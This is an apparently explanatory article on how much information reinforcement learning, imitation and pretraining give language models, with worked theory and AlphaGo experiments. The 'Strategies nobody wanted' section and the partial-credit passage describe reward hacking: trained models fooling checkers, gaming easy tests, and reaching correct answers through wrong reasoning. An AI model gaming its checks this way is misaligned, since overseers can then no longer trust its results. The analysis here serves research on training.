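Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies this kind of counting to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compares the information available per token in pretraining and in scored training.

In pretraining, specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and also using the preceding text reduces it to about 3, which Ord takes as typical for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he divides the storage in GPT-4's parameters, about $3\times10^{13}$ bits on his figures, by about $10^{13}$ training tokens and again gets 3 bits per token.

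For scored training, Ord starts with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem. One pass-or-fail score for that many tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software and research tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million output tokens, which lowers the figure to less than 0.000001 bits per token. So on long tasks, scored training provides something like a millionth of the information that pretraining provides for the same computation, and the fraction shrinks further as tasks get longer.

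The ratio is approximate. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the surprise in typical training text at about 1 bit per token, and much of that is wording that no model could predict. But an error of a factor of three, or even thirty, matters little when the ratio is a million.

The same article proves that the limit holds for the basic policy gradient. Write the update from one attempt $\tau$ as

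$$G = A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, meaning the score minus the baseline. The learner can compute the gradient factor without seeing any score. Whatever the update carries about the scoring function must therefore come through $A$, and cannot exceed the entropy of $A$. For a pass or a fail that is about 1 bit, however large the model. A training run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each then supplies at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained with scores directly from a base model, made 5.3 million attempts, so its ceiling was 5.3 million bits.

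Thinking Machines concluded that a small update should be enough to store what a model learns in such a run. They tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a much smaller set of added parameters, called an adapter. On mathematics problems, training an adapter with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of a Llama model.

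The proof does not cover algorithms that also learn to predict what the environment will do next. These can learn from everything they observe during an attempt, even if the attempt fails.

Ord notes several limits to his estimate. It is the most a model could learn from each method, and either may teach less. Scores for partial success can carry more than 1 bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt worked is nearly always worth knowing, while some of the bits in pretraining only record the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards. Ord still expects the gap to matter, and guesses that scored training will produce deep ability in the tasks developers choose but less breadth than pretraining did.

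### Can a few bits be enough?

Even if this arithmetic is right, a few bits from scores might be more useful than many bits from pretraining. The bit from a score is about whether the attempt did the task, which is what the developers want the model to learn, while most of the bits in pretraining are about which token comes next.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learner can use scores to separate useful features from irrelevant ones. Over many attempts at the same problem, features that help the learner succeed tend to occur with high scores, and the update reinforces them. Features that make no difference occur with high and low scores alike, so their effects on the update cancel out. A demonstration has no score, so a learner that copies it has to store the teacher's phrasing along with the useful steps.

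If this is right, scored training should still work when the learner has almost no room to store anything. Morris and colleagues kept the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed and trained only 13 added numbers, which adjust the model's weights along fixed directions. At 16 bits each, they total 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The training set was GSM8K, which has 7,500 school math word problems. The scored version used GRPO with four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, and each attempt was scored on whether its final answer matched exactly. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. For both methods, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best, averaged over three runs.

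| Numbers trained | Accuracy after scored training | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same accuracy.

This result is consistent with Ord's estimate. The scored run made about 90,000 attempts, so by Ord's counting it had up to 90,000 bits available, and the 13 numbers could hold at most 208 of them. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an attempt can supply more than one bit, but it does undermine the inference that learning few bits must produce a small improvement.

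Those 208 bits cannot contain a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance towards longer answers. Their other results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. With fewer than five trained numbers, Llama barely improved.

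The gain may be smaller than it looks. In another comparison in the same paper, with a different training and evaluation set-up, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%. The untrained model's score differs by 12 points between the two comparisons, which suggests that the format of prompts and answers affects scores considerably. The second comparison shows larger gains on harder tests, though. On 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 16.0%.

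Supervised fine-tuning also had a disadvantage unrelated to scores. It trained on solutions the model hadn't written, so some of its 208 bits may have been used to imitate their style. All the tasks were in mathematics.

The argument about the right objective therefore limits the scope of Ord's estimate but does not rebut it. A small amount of information can make a model reliable at a task it already does some of the time. But if the model can only guess, the relevance of that information does not help. In the corridor example, the score measures exactly the right thing, whether the learner found the exit, and a learner that guesses still needs a million attempts.

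A learner can also get more from one bit because of what it already knows. Chernowitz (2026), in *Leveraged Learning*, measures how much uncertainty about all possible questions a learner resolves per bit it receives. Suppose the learner in the corridor knows that the route is either left at every fork or right at every fork. Each fork taken alone is still a coin toss, so the uncertainties of the 20 forks add up to 20 bits, and one attempt resolves them all with a single bit. A learner that considers every route equally likely resolves only one bit per bit it receives, so the extra gain depends entirely on the prior knowledge being right.

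These counts do not predict how fast a model improves with more computation. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that scored training needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when running the model. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this estimate are limited.

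Low information per token would explain only part of such a pattern. If scored training needed 10,000 times more computation than pretraining for every improvement, the curve would keep its shape. Returns get worse only if the information per token falls as training goes on, which happens when attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts made so far, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times the attempts.

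### Why the updates are noisy

Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much each attempt can teach. How much a learner learns in practice depends on how well it can estimate, from a batch of attempts, which way to change the policy.

Go back to the corridor, and give the policy one adjustable number per fork, set so that left and right are equally likely. Let $s$ be the chance of a fully correct route. In the basic policy gradient without a baseline, a failed attempt contributes zero. A successful one contributes $+\tfrac12$ at every fork, since every turn was correct. The average contribution at a fork is then $s/2$ and the average of its square is $s/4$. The squared average divided by the average square is

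$$\frac{(s/2)^2}{s/4} = s,$$

and averaging over $N$ attempts raises this signal-to-noise ratio to about $Ns$. The learner therefore needs on the order of $1/s$ attempts before the direction stands out from the noise. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, prove the same scaling for a simplified model of multi-step reasoning. If each step has a roughly constant chance of success, $s$ shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the batch has to grow exponentially. At 90% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 12% of the time and a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts.

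Length adds noise even when the success rate stays the same. The score multiplies a sum with one term for each action:

$$r\,(z_1 + z_2 + \cdots + z_H), \qquad \text{where } z_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Each term averages to zero given what came before, so the terms behave like the steps of a random walk, and the variance of their sum grows with $H$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the score lies between 0 and 1 and the average squared size of each term is at most $C$, the variance of the estimate is at most $CH$. Averaging over $B$ attempts divides this bound by $B$. So a task ten times as long may need ten times as many attempts per update, each ten times as long.

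The noise comes from giving every action the same credit, so it takes many attempts to tell the useful steps from the unnecessary ones. Unlikely actions add to the noise. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) splits the variance at each action into the size of the gradient and the variation in the score after subtracting the baseline, and notes that unlikely actions can make the gradient extremely large.

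A better baseline reduces the noise. GRPO subtracts a single average as the baseline for the whole attempt. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) finds that this still leaves a large variance on long tasks. It also shows training runs in which the gradient surges and performance then collapses. The alternative is a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from the situation reached so far. If the predicted chance of success falls from 70% to 20% after one step, that step was probably a mistake, and the learner can detect it without waiting for hundreds of other attempts.

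But the critic can be wrong, and its errors push every update in the same wrong direction. A larger batch averages out noise but cannot remove this bias. Wei and colleagues compared training with and without a critic in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. The critic generally helped when batches were small, but with large batches GRPO, which has no critic, often did as well as the methods with one, or better than those that relied on it most.

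The batch size at which this happened grew with the length of the task. In Pendulum, a simple simulated balancing task, GRPO was ahead even with 4 attempts per update when attempts lasted 5 steps. At 25 steps it needed between 256 and about 1,000 attempts per update, depending on how heavily the other method relied on its critic, and at 200 steps it needed about 65,000 to match or beat the other method. In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, at 200 steps GRPO never caught up with the versions of the other method that relied less on the critic.

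### Partial credit and step scores

A more detailed score can greatly shorten the search. Suppose the learner in the corridor is told how many of its 20 turns were correct. For a random route, this number carries about 3.2 bits of information. By changing one turn at a time and checking whether the count rises or falls, the learner can work out the whole route within 20 attempts.

Separate pass-or-fail scores for each stretch of five forks help almost as much. Each stretch has only 32 possible patterns, and the learner can work on all four stretches at once, so it needs at most 32 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) proves a general version. With pass-or-fail feedback on each of $m$ segments, the learner's losses during training depend on a factor of

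$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, so more segments reduce the losses exponentially. If the feedback is instead the sum of the rewards in each segment, dividing the attempt further hardly helps. In the corridor, too, the total count of correct turns was already enough.

However, learning from a single number at the end can take far more attempts than learning from a reward after each step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a two-step task in which the learner knows exactly how the environment responds, but the reward depends on $d$ unknown quantities. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with a reward after each step, but exponentially in $d$ with only the total at the end.

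They also show when a score at the end is enough. The number of attempts their algorithm needs grows as $H^3$ times the task's coverability. Coverability is low if one fixed mix of situations and actions covers everything that any policy would encounter. If each route through the corridor leads to a different place, the coverability is about a million and the guarantee is useless. If only the current fork's position in the sequence matters, and the total score is a sum over the forks, the coverability is 2.

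Developers can also keep the same score but start with easier tasks. Motwani and colleagues built long problems by chaining GSM8K questions together, so that a babysitter's earnings in one question determined the price of a wallet in the next. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single questions but only 3.6% of chains of five. After training on chains of five alone, it solved 1.5% of such chains. When it trained on chains of one, then two, and so on up to five, with the same total computation and a score only for the final answer, it solved 9.8%. In their theory, this kind of curriculum reduces the number of attempts needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the task, as scoring each step would. It works only if someone can build easier versions of the task that teach skills the learner can use in the harder ones.

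Partial credit also changes what the learner aims for. A route with 19 correct turns out of 20 gets 95% of the marks but does not reach the exit. This does no harm in the corridor, since the route with the most marks is also the right one. In other tasks, a score for each step can steer the learner away from good solutions that begin with steps that look bad, such as sacrificing a piece in chess. Each additional score also creates another opportunity for reward hacking. If a program gets marks for each test it passes, the learner may collect marks on the easy tests and never solve the problem.

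Step scores that come from a model carry a further risk. One natural method is to fit a reward model to the final scores, so that its step rewards add up to the right totals, and then train the policy on those step rewards. Chen and colleagues show that doing this in two separate stages can leave the learner stuck. A mistaken reward model leads it to situations where nothing it observes would correct the mistake, and in the worst case no number of attempts is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the value of each action together, and by estimating the value of untested options optimistically.

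## Theory of range: which strategies each signal can lead to

More records or more attempts help only if the signal can lead to the strategy the learner needs. Three simple claims about the signals are each partly true but false as stated: records confine a learner to what people have already done, a learner that copies a teacher can at best equal it, and only a score can lead to new strategies.

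### Records and the actions nobody took

Suppose a hospital has the histories of 10,000 patients with the same infection, all treated with drug A. A learner can use these histories to predict who recovers on drug A. But the histories contain nothing about how the same patients would have done on drug B, and another 10,000 of the same kind would not help.

This gap matters for a program that has to choose the treatment, but not for one that only predicts recoveries on drug A. It is a central difficulty of offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of records that include scores. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a policy can do better than the people in the records only by acting differently from them. Training therefore requires estimating what would have happened if those people had acted differently.

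Theorists use the term coverage for how well the records can answer them. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be how often the best policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, as a share of all its steps, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the same pair in the records. The coverage coefficient is the worst ratio between the two:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If the records come from the best policy itself, $C^* = 1$. If the best policy takes some action in 10% of its steps and that action appears in only 0.1% of the recorded steps, $C^*$ is at least 100. If the action never appears in the records, $C^*$ is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard result for a task with $S$ situations and $H$ decisions. About $SH^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, but if $C^*$ is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed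 to do better than the people in the records.

That impossibility assumes that nothing connects one action to another. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that records can be good enough even with an infinite $C^*$ if the value of an action follows a simple formula. Patients on 10 mg and 30 mg of a drug reveal the effect of 20 mg if the effect is linear in the dose. (If it isn't, the learner will be wrong and the records won't show it.)

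A learner can also go wrong when the records contain few examples of some actions. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients recovered on drug A, and the only patient given drug B also recovered. A learner that picks the highest average will choose drug B. When many actions have rarely been tried, a few will always look excellent by luck, and this learner will pick one of them. The usual remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract from each action's average a penalty that shrinks as its number of records $n$ grows. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, drug A scores about 0.67 and drug B scores 0. The records then need to cover only one good policy well, not every policy the learner might consider.

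A pessimistic learner will also avoid a good drug that hardly anyone has tried. No analysis of the old records can fix that, so somebody has to prescribe the drug. Jiang and Xie mention that engineers often add a little randomness to systems that make one-off decisions, such as which article to show a reader, so that later records cover more options.

### Joining parts of different records

The coefficient $C^*$ compares single actions in single situations, so the best policy need not appear in the records as a complete attempt. Imagine that one recorded driver went from the harbour to the station and on to the airport, and that another went from the school to the station and on to the hospital. Nobody drove from the harbour to the hospital. If reaching the hospital scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a learner can still find the route by working backwards with the rule

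$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total score to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation it leads to. The road from the station to the hospital is worth 1. The road from the harbour leads to the station, so it is worth 1 as well, even though the driver who took it scored nothing.

Researchers call this stitching. Behaviour cloning on both drivers would send half the cars at the station to the airport, and cloning only the successful driver would leave out the road from the harbour. Levine and colleagues give the example of a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could probably learn to make a soup with onions and carrots without new practice.

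How well stitching works depends on the method. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024) describes a maze benchmark in which most recorded attempts are short and very few reach the goal. A learner trained on these attempts reached the goal from random starting points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an earlier model, Decision Transformer, has more difficulty with such tasks because it learns to imitate whole recorded sequences, given the score they achieved, and no sequence contains the full route.

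The two routes must also pass through the same situation. If the first driver was on a motorbike and the road to the hospital is closed to motorbikes, the routes can't be joined, because the description "at the station" left out the vehicle. The calculation can also go wrong, because each round of training uses the previous round's estimates as its targets. Jiang and Xie cite a proof that the estimates can diverge even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the right answer.

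Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two methods on the same $N$ records, for tasks whose total score is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bounds on the shortfall are

$$\underbrace{(C^*-1)H + \frac{SH}{N}}_{\text{cloning}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}} + \frac{C^*SH}{N}}_{\text{pessimistic offline learning}}.$$

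The first term for cloning does not shrink with more records, because a perfect copy of a flawed driver has the same flaws. With perfect demonstrations, $C^*$ is 1 and that term disappears. In that case, using the scores gains nothing unless the task has some helpful structure.

### When a copy beats its teacher

There is a short proof that a copy cannot beat its best teacher. Let $k$ teachers each answer an equal share of the questions, and let the model learn the resulting mixture of answers perfectly. If teacher $i$ has an expected score of $R_i$, the model's expected score is the average, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it:

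$$R_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i.$$

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this and then shows a way round it. The proof covers a model that picks its answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. But the user can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answers, until it gives the most probable one every time or almost every time. The effect is a majority vote among the teachers.

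If three teachers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is right 78.4% of the time. A model that samples from the mixture of their answers is still right only 70% of the time, but the same model at low temperature reaches 78.4%. With eleven such teachers, the low-temperature model would reach 92%.

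This improvement depends on the teachers making independent errors. If all three get the same questions wrong, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Each teacher must also be right more than half the time, since three independent teachers who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 35% of the time. A single teacher is enough if the errors are random slips. For example, a driver who takes the correct turn nine times in ten and a random one otherwise still takes the correct turn most often at every junction.

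Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models to continue records of online games, without showing them the board or the rules, and left out games by players above a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger players' moves were also less varied, which leaves less for a vote to correct. Most of the gain came from a fairly small number of positions, presumably those where many beginners blunder but in different ways.

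*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two further ways a model can outperform its teachers, using simulated experts who write about an invented world. The first applies when experts share misconceptions, so that a vote among them fails. If they write mostly about what they know, the right answers are still the most common on each subject. With enough specialists, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each specialist knew only 1% of the facts.

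In the other case, no expert knows the answer, but two experts each know half of it. For example, one knows who wrote a book and the other knows where that writer was born. A model trained on both answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step first.

A copy can therefore be more reliable than any of its teachers and contain more knowledge than any of them, but these results do not show that it can produce a move or a fact that none of the teachers had. Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of novel solutions.

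### Judging work one could not do

Even people who could never solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. An overseer's judgements can therefore train a learner to surpass the overseer, while the overseer's demonstrations could do so only through the vote-like effects described above.

A judgement may also be easier to learn from. In a maze, for example, the rule for scoring a path is that it must reach the exit without going through a wall. This rule is much shorter than a policy, which must give the right direction in every cell, and someone who has the rule can work out the directions by searching.

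Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make this argument precise, starting from a puzzle about language models. Developers often have a fixed collection of human comparisons between responses. The usual model of such a choice is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}},$$

so a response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons or take the detour through a reward model. The detour cannot add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of scoring functions, and training finds the exact optimum, then both routes end at the same policy.

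In their experiments, the longer route still performed better. They trained models to summarise online posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser for both routes. In the longer route, the reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the policy trained on the best and worst of them. With another language model as the judge, its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

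The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. The reward model finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Training on its scores then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while the direct route has to search among all policies. If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the gain fell to about one percentage point. The second scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary, so a judge would have to know the reference and could simply write it down, and there was no gain. These are good tests, but they come from one kind of task and fairly small models, and the paper claims only to have found the least evidence against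 this explanation.

The overseer must still be able to tell good work from bad. If an overseer picks the correct one of two long proofs only half the time, a million comparisons contain no information about which proofs are correct. If the overseer tends to pick the more confidently written proof, the comparisons train the learner to write confidently. Search makes this worse, because it can lead the learner to outputs the overseer never saw.

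Overseers can also disagree in a way that no score can express. Suppose Ann ranks three essays A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no three scores can match the majority's preferences. Swamy and colleagues mention such cycles as a reason to look for preference models that do not assign a single score to each response.

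### What a score does to the base model

When developers train a language model on a score, they usually include the KL penalty, which ties the result to the base model $\pi_0$. It is possible to work out exactly how. For one task, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

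Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective, and it becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It is the base model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

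Now take a strategy that the base model uses once in 1,000 attempts. It scores 1 and everything else scores 0. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, and the strategy's new probability is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 22{,}026}{0.001 \times 22{,}026 + 0.999} \approx 96\%.$$

At $\beta = 0.2$ the multiplier is only about 148, and the strategy ends up at 13%.

| Base probability | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
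|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.05% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A modest change in $\beta$ can thus make a rare strategy the usual one, and a benchmark score can jump even though training has only rescaled existing probabilities.

The table gives the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. At $\beta = 0.05$, a strategy that starts with a one-in-a-million probability should end up at 99.8%. But a learner that makes 10,000 attempts without improving has about a 1% chance of using the strategy, and so earning the reward, even once.

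This is the same coverage problem as in the hospital records, with the base model in place of the doctors. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that later training succeeds if and only if the pretrained model gives enough probability to good responses. It also finds that training on next-token prediction tends to improve this coverage, although the prediction loss can be a poor measure of how much.

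### Eliciting and creating a capability

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour inside this set more reliable, and creates one if it enlarges the set. By these definitions, training that raises a strategy from 0.1% to 96% would not have taught the model something new if the base model could already produce the strategy in practice.

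The definition needs a limited budget because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any proof. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this would rule out expansion on almost any problem whose solution is only text. A finite budget makes the distinction usable, but whether a strategy counts as within reach then depends on the size of the budget. A strategy that appears once in 1,000 attempts on average is unlikely to appear in ten attempts but almost certain to appear in 5,000.

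Li and Liu sort behaviours by how hard they are for the base model to reach:

- The model already produces some behaviours regularly, and demonstrations and scores both make them more dependable.
- Others are rare but turn up with enough sampling. A score can make these common, which is easy to mistake for creation.
- Some lie behind a barrier, a long run of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling hardly ever completes. Reaching them takes something extra, such as search, tools or feedback on single steps.
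- For behaviours with no support at all, a score has nothing to reinforce. The model needs new information.

The distinction between creating and eliciting a capability is different from the one between imitation and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model or a search program can create a capability in Li and Liu's sense, while scored training that stays close to the base model may only elicit one. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can be part of creating capabilities, but they credit the search or interaction that comes with it.

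*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that scored training creates new skills by improving steps the model can already do. Arithmetic supports this. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. The model could already do every step but almost never completed the whole solution, so it seems a matter of taste whether to call the result a new skill.

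*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that the general question is ill-posed. It proposes asking instead how often a given base model produces a complete solution to a given task, and how many of the component steps it has mastered. These questions are more useful than the general one because a developer can act on the answers. In the paper's synthetic experiments, training on a score of the final outcome helped only models that already reached some complete solutions. Mastery of the steps was not enough by itself. But when demonstrations were first used to teach a model to combine the steps, later training on the score produced large gains.

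### Strategies nobody wanted

The formula for $\pi^*$ depends only on a response's score and its base probability. Suppose the base model solves a task honestly with probability 0.001 and finds a shortcut that fools the checker with probability 0.01. Both responses score 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model takes the shortcut 91% of the time and solves the task honestly 9% of the time. A stronger penalty makes both less likely but leaves their ratio at ten to one.

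A score that checks only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) flagged mathematically wrong reasoning in 96.7% of 239 attempts with correct final answers. An automatic check may cost almost nothing per attempt, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) rightly treats a reward's cost and its validity as separate properties. Demonstrations carry less of this risk, because a model that imitates a teacher who never fools the checker sees no examples of how to fool it.

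### Numbers the theory needs and cannot supply

Applying the formula requires knowing a strategy's base probability, which is too small to measure for the interesting strategies. If a million attempts produce no success, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about three in a million. At $\beta = 0.05$, a strategy at that limit would end up at 99.9%, while one with a base probability of zero would stay at zero. So experimenters have to train the model and compare how many problems it solves in a large number of attempts before and after training.

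The formula also represents each response by a separate number that training can adjust independently. In a neural network, the same weights produce every response, so rewarding one solution changes the probability of others that the learner has never tried. This could make a distant strategy easier or harder to reach, and the derivation doesn't show which.

The other results have similar gaps. Applying the voting argument requires knowing how independent the teachers' errors are, and applying the argument from judgement requires knowing the point at which the overseer can no longer tell good work from bad. Computing $C^*$ for a set of records requires the best policy, which the learner is trying to find.

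## Experiments in games and driving: human records compared with a score

The board game Go offers the clearest comparison between human records and a score, because the AI company DeepMind built strong programs both with and without human games. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones, and the rules determine who wins.

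### From human games to self-play

The first AlphaGo learned from both human games and the results of games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) recount in *AlphaGo Zero* that the early versions started from thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. One network learned to predict the human's next move and then improved by policy gradient in games against itself. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position. During play, a search explored the likely moves and used the second network to help evaluate the resulting positions. This program beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a successor beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

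AlphaGo's now-famous move 37 in the second game against Lee surprised him and the commentators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites it as evidence that learners trained on a reward can invent new ideas. It is good evidence of that, but AlphaGo had first learned from human games. Learning from records evidently does not stop a program from going beyond them, provided that it is then trained on a score and uses search.

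AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, learned without human games. It knew the rules, began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play.

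| Program | Human games in training | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

(TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.)

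The 100–0 result exaggerates the effect of dropping the human games, because Zero also had a better network. When the team trained several designs on one fixed set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as Zero but started from human games. Zero beat it 89–11. Master also kept some hand-designed inputs and another component from the older programs, so the human games weren't the only difference. Still, these results give little evidence that the human games gave Master any lasting advantage.

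### The same network with two kinds of training

In a more direct test, Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as Zero's on games from KGS, an online Go server, and had it play using a similar search. They tested how well both networks predicted moves in professional games that neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
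| Picks the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Ahead at first | Ahead within 24 hours |

According to the article's text, the human-trained network predicted the winners better, but the article's table of errors, the source of the figures above, shows the opposite.

So the network that was worse at predicting human moves was better at winning. But 49% is high for a network trained without human games. Many professional moves must be ones that any strong player would find. After 40 days of training, the larger network matched the professionals' moves slightly more often (51.3%).

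The KGS games were played by amateurs, and the network learned to copy the loser's moves as well as the winner's, so the experiment tested behaviour cloning on mediocre demonstrations. Offline reinforcement learning might have learned more from the same games, because it would have used their results to choose among the recorded moves.

### Why Zero learned from more than wins

A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which is at most one bit, so the results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games come to less than a megabyte. Its search gave it much more feedback by producing a target for every move.

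In each position, the search ran 1,600 simulations. Each one followed a line of moves, favouring those that had looked good so far, that the network thought likely, or that the search had rarely tried. When the line reached a new position, the network estimated who was winning, and the search updated its averages for every move along the way. At the end, Zero counted how often the search had tried each move $a$ and turned the counts $N(a)$ into probabilities:

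$$\pi_a = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, a search that tried three moves 1,200, 300 and 100 times gives them 75%, about 19% and about 6%. The network then trained to minimise

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (+1 or −1), $v$ is the network's prediction of it, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$. The last term keeps the network's parameters small.

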